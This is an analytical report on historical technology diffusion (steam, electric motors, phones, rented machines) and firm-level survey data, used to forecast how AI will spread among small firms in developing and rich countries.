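The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted show that newer technologies reached non-Western countries with less delay relative to the West, but that the gap in depth of use grew. For a technology dating from 1820, the adoption lag was about 42 years longer outside the West than within it. For one dating from 1983, it was about 3 years longer. Across the same range of invention dates, depth of use outside the West fell from 55 percent of the Western level to 24 percent. The gap in depth widened in every version of the method they tried, by 0.37 to 0.89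 percent a year, with a main estimate of 0.50. But it did not widen steadily. The gaps for cars and telephones are wider than those for computers, and the invention date explains only 11 percent of the variation in depth outside the West.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the income gap they would produce. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The model reproduces about 75 percent of that widening. (People still quote the 80 percent from Comin and Mestieri's 2013 working paper.)

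In the nineteenth century, lags and depth each account for about half of the modelled widening of the income gap. In the twentieth, shrinking lags pulled incomes together, but the growing gap in depth more than offset this. If depth had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. This accounting result does not explain why depth diverged. Missing roads, scarce credit, taxes and political resistance to a technology would all appear in the data as low depth.

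### What the World Bank's arrival times measure

According to the World Bank, lower-income countries got the steam engine after about 80 years, electricity after 40 and the internet after 20. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch in November 2022.

The contrast is striking, but the two halves measure different things:

- The three numbers are about *lower-income* countries and the ChatGPT figure is about *middle-income* ones. Low-income countries supplied less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).
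- The numbers are delays in years, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of a world total. Low- and middle-income countries have 6.8 billion people, more than four-fifths of humanity, so half of the traffic still means much lighter use per person than in rich countries.
- The 2026 report describes the 80 years in two ways. In one place it is the time steam took to "reach" lower-income countries. In another it is the gap between first use in rich countries and *wide* adoption in poorer ones, which is a much later event.

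The arrival times are also not independent evidence, because the Bank's report cites Comin and Mestieri for them. They don't closely match that paper, either. Its lag at the 90th percentile, the slow end of its estimates, is 17 years for personal computers and 9 for the internet, while the Bank gives 20 years for both. The Bank's number makes more sense as a rough figure for wide adoption.

This is all consistent with the claim that AI arrived unusually fast. No technology in the historical data spread across borders as quickly as ChatGPT did. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo report that the American share of ChatGPT traffic fell from over 70 percent at launch to around 25 percent within a month.

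### Choosing between arrival and depth

If Comin and Mestieri's trend lines are extended to a technology dating from 2022, poorer countries would get it about a year after rich ones but use it only about a fifth as deeply. The trends therefore imply convergence in when countries get a technology, but divergence in how deeply they use it.

When a technology arrives in a country matters for questions about access, such as whether a fraudster there can use a chatbot to write convincing messages. Depth of use is a better guide for forecasting output, jobs and incomes, because differences in depth account for the twentieth-century divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries. Nearly every country now has some chatbot users, so arrival lags no longer distinguish countries where AI will change much work from those where it won't. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25 percent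 of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

A forecaster who needs an arrival date should count the years behind the leading countries, not the years since invention. For example, Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find an average lag of 37 years, but the middle 80 percent of countries lie between 36 and 38. Almost all of that lag was a wait for the cars to become practical anywhere. Dating AI from the research of the 1950s would likewise give even the United States a lag of more than 60 years.

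The forecast should also give a range. The middle 80 percent of countries got electricity between 16 and 71 years after its invention, and the internet between 3 and 9 years after. The range will therefore be much narrower if the forecaster compares AI to the internet than if they compare it to electricity, so they should say which comparison they used.

The main challenge to a pessimistic forecast about depth of use comes from Fink and colleagues, who added six newer technologies to the historical data. They too find that developing countries fell further behind in their use of technologies dating from before 1990. The trend reverses for later technologies, with depth of use in developing countries at 110 percent of the rich-country level for 2G mobile networks, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G.

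If AI follows that pattern, the forecast of a fifth is far too low. But those three networks are the only post-1990 technologies in the data, and the figures count everyone a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. The same study's figure for cellphones, which comes from the older data, is 43 percent. The estimates also rest on few countries, since only 23 of the 110 with 2G data passed the quality checks. The reversal is therefore good evidence that signals now reach poor countries quickly, but weak evidence of how much people there use them.

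### Objections to using these histories for AI

The World Bank says AI has spread fast in developing countries because it runs on phones and computers that people already own, without a new grid or new machines, many of the tools are cheap or free, and users can switch between them easily. This is a good reason not to use the arrival times of past technologies to predict AI's, but a weaker reason to ignore how deeply those technologies were used. The World Bank also finds that people in developing countries use AI less often and less deeply, because digital skills and locally adapted tools are scarce. Gaps in phone and internet use carry over to AI too, since a smartphone tool can only reach people who have a smartphone.

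Another objection is that many of the old series count machines rather than how much they are used. A tractor counts once whether it ploughs one farm or ten, so a country where farmers share tractors looks further behind than it is. Counting idle office computers causes the opposite error. But some of the series measure output, including tons of steel and electricity generated, and these also show the gap. For electricity, average depth is about half the Western level. For AI, a measure closer to output, such as the amount of work firms give to it, would be better than counts of accounts or visits, which have the same problem as counts of machines.

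The choice of technologies also introduces survivorship bias. Comin and Mestieri started from a dataset of 104 technologies and kept the 25 with good coverage in both rich and poor countries and with data on their early spread. Inventions that never reached poor countries were unlikely to be selected, so the average lag is probably too short for a typical invention. They say that they treat the 25 as representative and know of no more comprehensive data. The bias matters less for AI because chatbots have already reached most countries, so other technologies that got that far are a reasonable comparison for what happens next.

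Another weakness is that the method gives each country a fixed depth for each technology, as if its use could never catch up after the early burst. Comin and colleagues found that, within a typical technology, countries converged by about 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. At 4 percent, a gap halves in about 17 years. Some of that convergence comes from late starters moving along the same curve, which the method attributes to the lag. If the rest reflects a real increase in depth, a forecast of a fifth might hold for the 2030s but be much too low for the 2050s.

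Forecasters can test whether poorer countries are catching up in depth of use faster with AI than with past technologies by tracking the same measure of use per person, or per firm, over several years. If the gap with richer countries closes by much more than 4 percent a year, that would mean the historical record on depth is too pessimistic for AI. A rise in the number of countries with some users would not show this, because it measures only whether AI has arrived.

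## How past technologies spread where most firms were small

National records show how long a technology took to reach a country and how much the country then used it, but not which firms adopted it or why others didn't. For that, forecasters need studies of the firms themselves, and the case they choose can determine their forecast. A forecaster who compares AI with mobile phones will expect it to reach nearly every shop, while one who compares it with office computers in Portugal will expect many firms to buy it and few to gain much.

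A past technology is a good match for AI if similar factors helped or hindered its spread, even if the technology itself was very different. The electric motor is one example, because a workshop could buy a small one and pay for power as it used it, just as a small firm can pay for AI as it uses it. The cases below come from Japan, Uganda, Kenya, India, Pakistan and southern Europe. They are not a random sample, because economists tend to study technologies that spread surprisingly well or surprisingly badly and leave out those in between.

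### Power in small amounts

In 1909, less than a quarter of Japan's manufacturing workers were in factories with five or more people, according to the country's first manufacturing census. Steam engines suited few of the smaller workplaces, because the owner had to buy the engine and build a large, complicated workshop around it. Electric motors running on purchased power needed no generator on site.

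*Mechanical Power in the Industrialization of Japan* (Minami 1977) traces the change from water wheels to steam engines to electric motors. By Minami's later figures, steam engines supplied about 75 percent of Japan's horsepower in 1910, and electric motors supplied 80 percent by 1930. Minami argued that motors favoured small-scale manufacturing because they allowed a simpler layout. That claim can't be tested with national horsepower totals, because large factories dominate them.

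Kotani (2025), in *Connecting to Electricity*, digitised official records of individual plants and found that mainly the large ones had steam engines. Once the electricity grid arrived, plants of every size adopted electric motors at similar rates.

Towns with electricity might have been growing anyway, so Kotani used a source of early access that was unrelated to local business, the town's potential for hydropower. Most of the new power was hydroelectric, and places with steep, full rivers got it sooner. Before the grid expanded, a town's hydropower potential was unrelated to its manufacturing. Afterwards the two were correlated, which suggests that electricity caused the growth.

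New businesses accounted for 70 percent of electricity's effect on the use of motors and 87 percent of its effect on manufacturing jobs. A survey asking existing workshops whether they planned to buy a motor would have missed most of these effects. A survey of existing firms' AI plans could miss most of AI's effects for the same reason.

Running costs mattered too. In 1900, electricity cost 1.5 to 3 times as much in Osaka and Tokyo, which relied on thermal power, as in Kyoto and Fukushima, which relied on hydropower. The rapid expansion came after engineers learned to send cheap hydropower over long distances.

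Small motors are probably the most encouraging precedent for AI in small firms. In both cases a distant supplier makes the big investment, in a power station or a data centre, and customers pay for what they use. AI demands more skill, however, because the value of an AI tool depends heavily on what its user asks of it, while a motor turns a saw equally well for anyone who switches it on. Kotani also notes that studies of electrification in today's developing countries disagree, with some finding large effects and others only modest gains.

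### Renting a machine by the hour

Some machines aren't made in sizes that suit small firms. A thickness planer, which shaves boards to an even depth, costs about 4,000 dollars in Uganda, or 18 months of profit for an average carpentry firm. In *Achieving Scale Collectively*, Bassi, Muoio and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,115 owners of carpentry, metalwork and grain milling workshops in Ugandan towns. The average carpentry firm had four to five employees. Fewer than 10 percent of the carpenters who made doors owned a planer, but about half rented one, usually from another carpenter nearby.

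Renting worked because the machines were often idle. The average owner used a machine for 24 hours a week and rented it out for another 11. According to the online appendix to *Achieving Scale Collectively* (2022), about a year of rental income covered the price of a typical machine.

The other two trades rented far less, and the comparison shows when a rental market is likely to appear.

| Trade | Average price of machines used | Weekly hours on the main product | Types of machine used | Types rented |
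|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpentry | $1,642 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Metalwork | $221 | 18 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Grain milling | $871 | 45 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

A metalworker can buy a typical machine with about a month's profit, so there is little reason to rent one. A grain mill costs more, but its owner uses it for most of the working week, which leaves few hours to rent it out. Renting suits carpenters better because their machines are expensive and often idle. Carpenters also work close together, with an average of 26 competitors within 500 metres, and they make similar doors in similar steps, so they can use each other's machines.

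Renting has its own costs. Renters carry their wood to the owner's workshop and back, and often wait for a turn, according to *Achieving Scale Collectively*, Microeconomic Insights' plain-language summary of the study. Bassi and colleagues estimate that the transport and waiting add about 40 cents to every dollar of rent.

Among the door makers, 5 percent of firms have more than ten workers if a firm means everyone who works for one owner, but 33 percent do if it means everyone who uses the same machines. A technology that only firms with more than ten workers can adopt would therefore exclude far fewer carpenters than a business census suggests.

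Renting machines raises output much less than it raises adoption. In a model fitted to the survey, going from no renting to renting without added costs raises mechanisation by 192 percent but output per worker by only 12 percent. The actual market achieves more than half of the possible gains. These figures depend on the model, since they don't come from an experiment. Still, they are a reason not to convert AI adoption rates directly into growth.

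The carpenters are a poor comparison for chatbots, which suppliers already sell in small units as monthly subscriptions, but a better one for robots. They may also be a useful comparison for the people who set up AI systems, whom a small firm can't afford to employ full time. An accountant who connected AI tools for fifty nearby traders would play much the same role as the owner of a planer. But traders' records vary more than doors do, so each new customer would mean more work for the accountant than for the planer's owner.

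### Phones and mobile money

Mobile phones spread among small firms without a rental market. A phone is cheap, and a trader who buys one can call a supplier the same day without changing anything else in the business. In the World Bank's 2026 survey of formal firms in six developing countries, 87 percent of firms with 5 to 19 workers used text messages or messaging apps.

Mobile money relied on those phones. Kenya's M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007, lets people send money by text message. Safaricom paid for the system and recruited shopkeepers to exchange cash for electronic balances, so a customer needed only a basic phone. The payment records can support other services. According to the World Bank, M-Pesa has used AI to assess the credit of 18 million people whom banks did not serve.

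Mobile money did not do as well everywhere as it did in Kenya. In South Africa, where far more people already had bank accounts, the operator Vodacom closed its version of M-Pesa in 2016. *Accelerating AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from the IFC, the World Bank's arm for private investment, cites mobile money as evidence that poor countries can skip stages of a technology's development, but warns that this is "neither automatic nor guaranteed".

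Payment services also differ from most AI tools in that they become more useful to each user as more people join, so they can stall for years and then spread very fast. A chatbot that drafts letters is just as useful to a trader when no one else in town has one. AI tools should therefore find their first users more easily than mobile money did, but their use may not accelerate as suddenly.

The spread of phones is a close precedent for the spread of chatbots, which run on them, but a poor guide to the spread of AI that takes over a firm's work, because most traders who bought a phone went on buying and selling much as before.

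### Tools that firms own and barely use

A technology such as office software can be common and still change little. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) reports on a survey designed to separate the technologies a firm has from those it relies on. For each business task, such as keeping accounts or managing stock, interviewers ask which methods the firm uses and which it uses most. A firm might own accounting software and still do most of its accounts by hand.

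The survey covers 11 countries, from Malawi and Burkina Faso to South Korea. The Brazilian sample comes from one state and the Indian one from two, so *Bridging the Technological Divide* gives no national figures for either country. It converts answers to a score from 1 to 5 and counts a firm as close to the frontier if its average is above 3.5, which roughly means that the firm uses digital technology for most of its business.

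The same economists, with Kyungmin Lee, wrote a paper on what earlier digital technologies can teach about AI, which the World Bank lists as a background paper for its 2026 report. The report concludes that many firms in low- and middle-income countries have modern technologies but use them less intensively than firms in rich countries do. In its survey of six developing countries, about seven in ten small formal firms use standard business software such as spreadsheets, but fewer than a third of their workers use a computer every day. Part of that gap exists because some jobs, such as bricklaying, don't require a computer.

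Southern Europe offers a clue to why firms with computers may gain little from them. Productivity in Italy, Spain and Portugal, where firms are small by rich-country standards, fell behind Germany's from the mid-1990s. Schivardi and Schmitz (2020), in *The IT revolution and Southern Europe’s two lost decades*, blame weak management, which they think did harm in three ways:

- Badly managed firms gained less from the computers they bought.
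- Computers made good management more important, so existing weaknesses cost more.
- Computers raised pay for skilled people in other countries, and some of southern Europe's best-qualified workers left.

In their model, these effects account for 35 percent of the gap that opened between Italy and Germany from 1995 to 2008, 47 percent of Spain's gap and 81 percent of Portugal's. Better management closed the gap in the model, but subsidies for computers or education did not. These shares are estimates of what the mechanism could produce if the model is right, and they don't rule out other causes, such as the cheap credit that flowed into the region in those years.

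Firm-level evidence makes the explanation more plausible. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American multinationals in Europe got more output from information technology than other multinationals did in the same countries, often with the same equipment. They traced the difference to how the American firms hired, promoted and rewarded people.

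Something similar may already be happening with AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI use in organisations, describes a study by Bick and colleagues of the large gap in adoption between the United States and Europe. The mix of firms, management practices and differences between workers each explain part of the gap.

Well-managed firms tend to grow, so it is hard to separate the effect of management from that of firm size. If large firms adopt more, good management may be the reason. A small firm with an able owner should gain from AI if management matters, but may not if size does. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, finds that larger firms use advanced digital technologies more, whatever their industry, and that education, computer skills and earlier use of digital tools also matter. Adopters are mostly more productive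 too, but part of their lead comes from those other advantages.

Among the slow cases, southern Europe's adoption of information technology is the closest parallel to AI, since both technologies apply to office work in almost any industry. One difference is that AI might make up for some weak management, though an early trial in Kenya is not encouraging. According to the World Bank, an AI business mentor there helped small firms that were already doing well and hurt those that were doing badly.

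### When workers lose from a better tool

Firms sometimes don't use a profitable technology they already have, because the people who would have to use it are better off without it. A clear example comes from Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories produce 30 million hand-stitched footballs a year. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes a cutting die that Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented to waste less of the artificial leather. The old dies cut at most 256 pentagons from a sheet, and the new one about 272, according to Columbia News' *Columbia Economists Use Soccer Balls to Study the Adoption of Innovative Technology*.

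The saving was about 1 percent of total costs. Since the firms' average profit margin was 8 percent, that would raise a typical firm's profits by more than a tenth. The researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random, with a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. After 15 months, five of them were using it.

The die was free, so cost could not explain this. Interviews suggested that the cutters were the obstacle. Most firms paid them by the piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the new die slowed them down while they learned to use it. Some told owners that the die didn't work.

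J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a test of this explanation. The researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. Owners in both groups got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In one group, the researchers also explained why employees might be resisting, and offered one worker at each stage of production a bonus of about a month's wages for showing the owner that he could use the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms still active in the bonus group had adopted the die, compared with none of the 13 still active in the other group.

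The sample is tiny, though the difference is statistically significant. The researchers argue that the bonus was too small to have worked just by covering the firm's costs. But the bonus came with an explanation of why the cutters disliked the tool, which may have led owners to doubt the cutters' reports about it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the explanation.

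Adoption in Sialkot had no clear relationship with firm size or managerial ability. The 132 producers employed about 12,000 workers, an average of about 90 each, so they were not tiny firms. A threshold calculation would have predicted that they would all adopt a free die, and nearly all of those predictions would have been wrong.

The football example therefore fits AI well in firms large enough for the owner and the clerks to work separately. It may even understate workers' resistance. The cutters faced a few slow weeks, for which a month's wages was fair compensation, while a clerk who helps to automate invoicing may lose the job altogether. The example fits the self-employed poorly, because a shopkeeper who does her own accounts has nobody to persuade and keeps whatever time she saves.

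### Technologies that change the size of firms

Firms that adopt automation can grow at other firms' expense, but a technology can also reshape an industry whose firms have no use for it. Fishermen on the coast of Kerala, in southern India, used to buy their boats from a local builder, partly because they knew little about any other. *Market Integration, Demand, and the Growth of Firms* (Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller, 2018) examines what happened to the builders after mobile phones arrived.

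Phones first changed where fishermen sold their catch. A fisherman at sea could call several markets and land his fish where the price was best. The share who sold in their local market fell from 95 percent to around 60 percent, according to a World Bank blog post on the study. Fishermen who landed in other ports saw other builders' boats and learned how long those boats lasted. They began ordering from the better builders, who hired more workers and had each one specialise more. The worst builders closed, boats improved, and the average cost of building one fell.

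No builder needed a phone for this to happen. The boatyards had stayed small because each had a captive local market, and the spread of phones ended that. Counting phones in boatyards would have missed this effect.

AI could have the same effect wherever customers can't judge sellers they don't know, if it helps them compare quality, read reviews in another language or check a quotation. But the boat-building case may not generalise far. Fishermen have good reason to look for the best builder because a boat is a large purchase and lives depend on it, while few people would cross town to buy better tomatoes.

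Electric motors had the opposite effect in Japan, where they helped new firms to open. Kotani also cites Reichardt (2024), who linked the switch from steam to electricity with a fall in the average size of American manufacturing plants. Whether firms grew or shrank depended on what had kept them at their old size. Boatyards in Kerala grew when cheaper communication let customers learn about other builders, while factories shrank when cheaper power freed them from the cost of a steam engine.

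Changes like these can also give a short delay lasting effects. A Japanese municipality's population growth between 1908 and 1935 was 10 percent higher for each year earlier it got electricity. Municipalities that got it early still have more firms and higher sales per employee. Kotani attributes this to new firms attracting others, which left towns that got power later competing with established clusters.

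### Scoring a new technology

The table below lists questions about a new technology, drawn from these cases. A score of 2 means the answer helps the technology reach small firms, 1 means it slows the spread, and 0 means it blocks the spread. The scores are judgements for a registered firm with 5 to 19 workers in a fragmented economy.

| Question | Chatbots | AI agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
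| Can the firm buy a small amount? | 2: free, or a monthly fee | 2: a monthly fee or payment by use | 0: a whole machine, plus fitting |
| Can it rent or share? | 2: the supplier already spreads the cost | 1: it can share help with setting up | 1: only near firms with similar products |
| Does the technology work without reorganising the firm? | 2: it works beside paper records | 1: it needs digital records and rules about what it may do alone | 0: it needs a rearranged workplace |
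| Do the people who must use it gain? | 2: users save their own time | 1: the owner gains, clerks may lose | 1: the owner gains, operators may lose |
| **Overall** | **2** | **1** | **0** |
| Likely effect on firm size | Unclear | Could go either way | Probably larger firms |

The overall score is the lowest of three numbers: the score for reorganisation, the score for who gains, and the higher of the scores for buying and renting. Only the higher of those last two counts because a firm that can rent a machine doesn't need to buy one. Adding up all the scores would have given the football die a good result, since it was free and easy to install, and would have hidden the one problem that stopped it from spreading.

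Under this rule, steam engines and the football die score 0, rented planers score 1, and phones and small motors score 2. These scores match how far each technology spread, but the match doesn't test the rule, because the rule was based on the same cases. In a proper test, someone would score a technology that wasn't used to write the questions, without knowing how far it had spread.

A forecaster can use the score to choose the fixed cost for a threshold calculation. If a technology scores 2, the forecaster can set the fixed cost close to zero and concentrate on running costs and on whether the tool is useful. For a score of 1, it is safer to run the calculation with a wide range of fixed costs. For a score of 0, the calculation should include the full cost of installation and reorganisation, and most small firms will probably fall below the threshold.

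A high score does not mean that firms use a technology deeply. Chatbots score 2 partly because a firm can use them without changing how it works, which may also be a reason to expect shallow use. The World Bank reports that in Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand already use some form of AI, mostly chatbots on phones. That share is remarkably high for firms that keep paper records, but they have adopted AI without digitizing them.

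Scores depend on the firm as well as the technology. For a self-employed trader, an AI agent scores 2 on "who gains", because she is both the owner and the clerk. But if she keeps her accounts in a notebook, it scores 0 on "reorganisation", which makes its overall score 0. A supplier could raise that score by offering an agent that works from voice messages and photographs of the notebook. Forecasters should therefore score the product that firms can buy, and rescore it when it changes.

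If a score is wrong, the adoption gap between large and small firms should be wider or narrower than expected. In the World Bank's American sample, firms with 20 or more workers were about twice as likely as smaller ones to use chatbots (51 against 24 percent) and three times as likely to use agents or automate processes with AI (42 against 14 percent). In the six developing countries, the figures were 27 against 17 percent for chatbots and 14 against 8 percent for agents or automation, so the ratio of large-firm to small-firm use was only slightly higher for the second group of tools.

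The order is right in both samples, but the gap for chatbots is larger than a score of 2 would predict. The score may be too generous, or the measure may exaggerate the gap, because a firm may count as a user even if only one employee uses a chatbot for work. If every worker had a 3 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, 26 percent of ten-person firms and 78 percent of fifty-person firms would count as users.

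## Measuring which firms use AI now

In a World Bank survey, an average of 20 percent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used an AI chatbot, well below the 34 percent of American firms that did when asked the same question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Comparing that figure with the World Bank's 20 percent would wrongly suggest that the six developing countries were slightly ahead.

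A forecast needs a starting level, and the published figures for a single country can differ by a factor of four.

### Figures from 18 to 78 percent for one country

The US Census Bureau asks businesses of every size whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. When every firm counts equally, 18 percent report using it. Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment and estimated that 32 percent of workers are at a firm that uses AI. They also found that employees themselves used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in 23 percent of firms. So in roughly one firm in 20, and perhaps more, staff use AI although the firm does not report using it.

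Senior executives report far more use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked almost 6,000 of them the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The share reporting that their firm used AI was 78 percent in the United States, 71 percent in Britain, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia, and averaged 69 percent. The executives chose from a list that ranged from text generation to robots and self-driving vehicles.

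Surveys of workers fall in between. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that also asked workers how long they used it, and estimates that it took up 5.2 percent of all American working hours.

| What the American figure counts | Period | Share |
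|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Firms where employees used generative AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 23% |
| Workers in firms that used AI (Census survey) | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Workers in firms that used AI language models (executive survey) | Nov 2025 | 54% |
| Workers in firms that used any AI (executive survey) | Nov 2025 | 78% |
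| Working hours spent using generative AI | Jan–Feb 2026 | 5% |

### Why the surveys disagree

Yotzov and colleagues describe the 78 percent as a share of firms, but Allen describes it as employment-weighted, and Bick and colleagues report that it falls to 69 percent without the weights. The 78 percent is therefore best read as the share of workers whose firms use AI. The sample also heavily overrepresents large firms, so the 69 percent does not measure the share of all American firms that use AI. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 percent of American firms but only 38 percent of the sample.

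Allen thinks sampling and the choice of what to count are probably the main reasons for the disagreement. They seem to be a smaller part of it, because weighting both the Census and executive figures by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between them.

Question wording probably explains much of the remaining difference between survey estimates. When Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asked firms about different uses of AI in early 2025, 4 percent said they used it to produce goods or services and 20 percent said they used it for some business purpose. The Census Bureau asked only about producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". A growth rate calculated across that change counts both new users and existing users that the old question missed.

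Listing examples of AI in a survey question also affects how many firms report using it. The Census Bureau asks one general question, while Eurostat lists eight technologies and asks about each. Bick and colleagues used the pattern across European countries to project that 34 percent of American firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if asked Eurostat's questions. That is double the share the Census Bureau found with its broader wording later that year.

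Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know more about their firms' use of AI than the people who answer government surveys. In Germany, only 26 percent of firms reported using AI in Eurostat's survey, compared with 65 percent in the executive survey. Better-informed respondents are unlikely to explain this 39-point gap, because Eurostat's survey goes to the person in charge of a firm's information technology, who should know. The year or so between the surveys probably does not explain most of it either, since the executive survey's figure for Britain rose by only 10 points over most of that year. Bick and colleagues suggest two other causes. The executive sample had too many large firms, at least in the United States, and the questionnaire first asked executives about their own use of AI, which they may then have counted as the firm's.

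The Census survey has weaknesses too. Bonney and colleagues report that only around 10 percent of businesses responded during the period when it included extra AI questions. Allen notes that 10 to 11 percent of respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI.

A forecast of how many American workers are in firms that use AI could cautiously start at 32 percent, with 78 percent as an upper bound. The 5 percent of hours spent using AI is more relevant to a forecast of how much work AI does, although using AI for an hour does not mean that an hour of work was automated. Among firms that use AI, 66 percent use it only to help people with their tasks, and 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions. Later figures should come from the same survey as the starting figure, because a change of questionnaire would look like a change in adoption.

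### Firm size in rich countries

In spring 2026, 37 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32 percent of those with 100 to 249 and less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December and then, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In August, Poleg's chart of the same survey still showed about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest using AI.

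Most people who answer for large firms must be applying a stricter test than whether anyone at the firm uses AI, such as whether management has introduced the tool. About four in ten American workers use generative AI for their jobs, so nearly every firm with 250 employees must have at least one user. If one user were enough, the share of these firms reporting use would be close to 100 percent, not 37 percent. In a two-person firm, the owner's use probably counts, so the Census figures may understate the difference between small and large firms.

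The smallest American firms use AI more than their size alone would suggest. Allen points out that young firms, which are more likely to be small, are active users. AI use at a new two-person software consultancy in Texas is a poor guide to AI use at a two-person grocery shop in Lagos.

Firms' use of AI differs widely between European countries, where Eurostat surveys only firms with at least 10 workers. Bick and colleagues report that more than 35 percent of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden in early 2025, but fewer than 10 percent did in Greece, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. The EU average was 8 percent in 2023. Factors such as occupation, industry and firm size account for 55 percent of the average gap in workers' AI use between the United States and the European countries Bick and colleagues surveyed. Together with whether employers encourage workers to use AI, these factors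 account for nearly all of the gap.

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption in Denmark was associated with firm size, digital infrastructure and educated staff, while productivity explained little. This helps with forecasting because size and education are easier to measure than productivity in most countries.

### Small firms are alike, larger ones are not

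The World Bank's 2026 survey gives the best comparison between rich and developing countries because firms in all of them answered the same questions. Elwyn Davies and colleagues analysed it in a background paper for the Bank's report. The samples were 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, 358 in Jordan and 392 in the United States. The averages weight each developing country equally.

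Besides chatbots, the survey covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and the use of AI to automate a firm's processes. On average, 10 percent of firms in the six developing countries had at least one of these two uses, compared with 24 percent in the United States. The difference comes mainly from larger firms.

| American lead over the six developing countries, in points | Firms with 5–19 workers | Firms with 20 or more |
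|---|---|---|
| Basic digital tools | 3 | 6 |
| Chatbots | 7 | 24 |
| Agents or process automation | 6 | 28 |
| Any AI | 9 | 24 |
| Depth index | 13 | 48 |

The World Bank calls the depth index "AI sophistication". A firm scores higher if it uses any AI, if it uses agents, process automation or AI-driven robots, if it applies AI to advanced tasks or several business functions, and if it has a customised system. The score for larger American firms is set at 100, and on that scale larger firms in the six developing countries average 52. The index is only a rough guide to depth of use as this report defines it, because a firm can have a customised system and still do most of its work without it.

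Differences in the use of basic digital tools cannot explain the contrast, since larger firms in the developing countries are only 6 points behind on websites, messaging apps and standard software. However, a firm needs very little to count as a user of these tools, and a single spreadsheet is enough for software.

Sampling error is a bigger concern, because the American sample is small. If half of its firms had fewer than 20 workers, the chatbot gap could be from about 1 to 13 points among small firms and from about 17 to 31 among larger ones. The contrast is therefore probably real, but the size of either gap is uncertain. Some of the gap among larger firms may also reflect firm size, because American firms in the "20 or more" group are probably bigger than Kenyan ones.

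In this survey, the mix of small and larger firms explains almost none of the overall gap. The published averages imply that about two-thirds of the firms the survey represents are small, both in the United States and in the six developing countries. If those six countries had the American mix but kept their own rates of use for each firm size, their overall rate of chatbot use would rise by less than one percentage point.

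Counting workers instead of firms gives a very different result. Suppose firms with 20 or more workers employ 80 percent of workers in a concentrated economy and 20 percent in a fragmented one. If the concentrated economy has the American chatbot rates (24 percent of smaller firms and 51 percent of larger ones) and the fragmented economy has the six-country rates (17 and 27 percent), then 46 percent of workers in the concentrated economy are in firms that use chatbots, compared with 19 percent in the fragmented one. If we change firm sizes and rates of use one at a time and average over the two possible orders, as in the threshold calculation, firm sizes account for about 11 points of the gap and different rates of use among firms of similar size account for 16. This assumes that street sellers and family shops use chatbots as often as formal firms with 5 to 19 workers, so it probably understates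 the effect of firm size.

A forecaster should therefore model two separate changes in developing countries. Larger firms might catch up with American firms in their use of AI, and workers might move from tiny firms into larger ones. Catching up could take a few years, but firm sizes have usually changed much more slowly.

### Which firms in developing countries use AI

Among firms in the same country and sector, those with above-median management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. This correlation does not show that better management would raise adoption, but it is consistent with southern Europe's experience with computers.

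The World Bank's regression uses the logarithm of productivity, so its result implies that doubling a firm's productivity raises its chance of adopting AI by less than one percentage point. The effect stated in the World Bank's text is much larger: a firm with 1 percent higher productivity is 1.2 percent more likely to adopt AI. The smaller effect is closer to the Danish result.

Firms also do not need digital records to start using AI. In Nigeria, 21 percent of paper-based firms use some form of AI, about the same as the 20 percent of all surveyed firms in the six countries that use chatbots. The two measures differ slightly, but poor record-keeping is evidently not much of a barrier to starting to use AI. It is a much greater barrier to using agents, which need records that a program can read.

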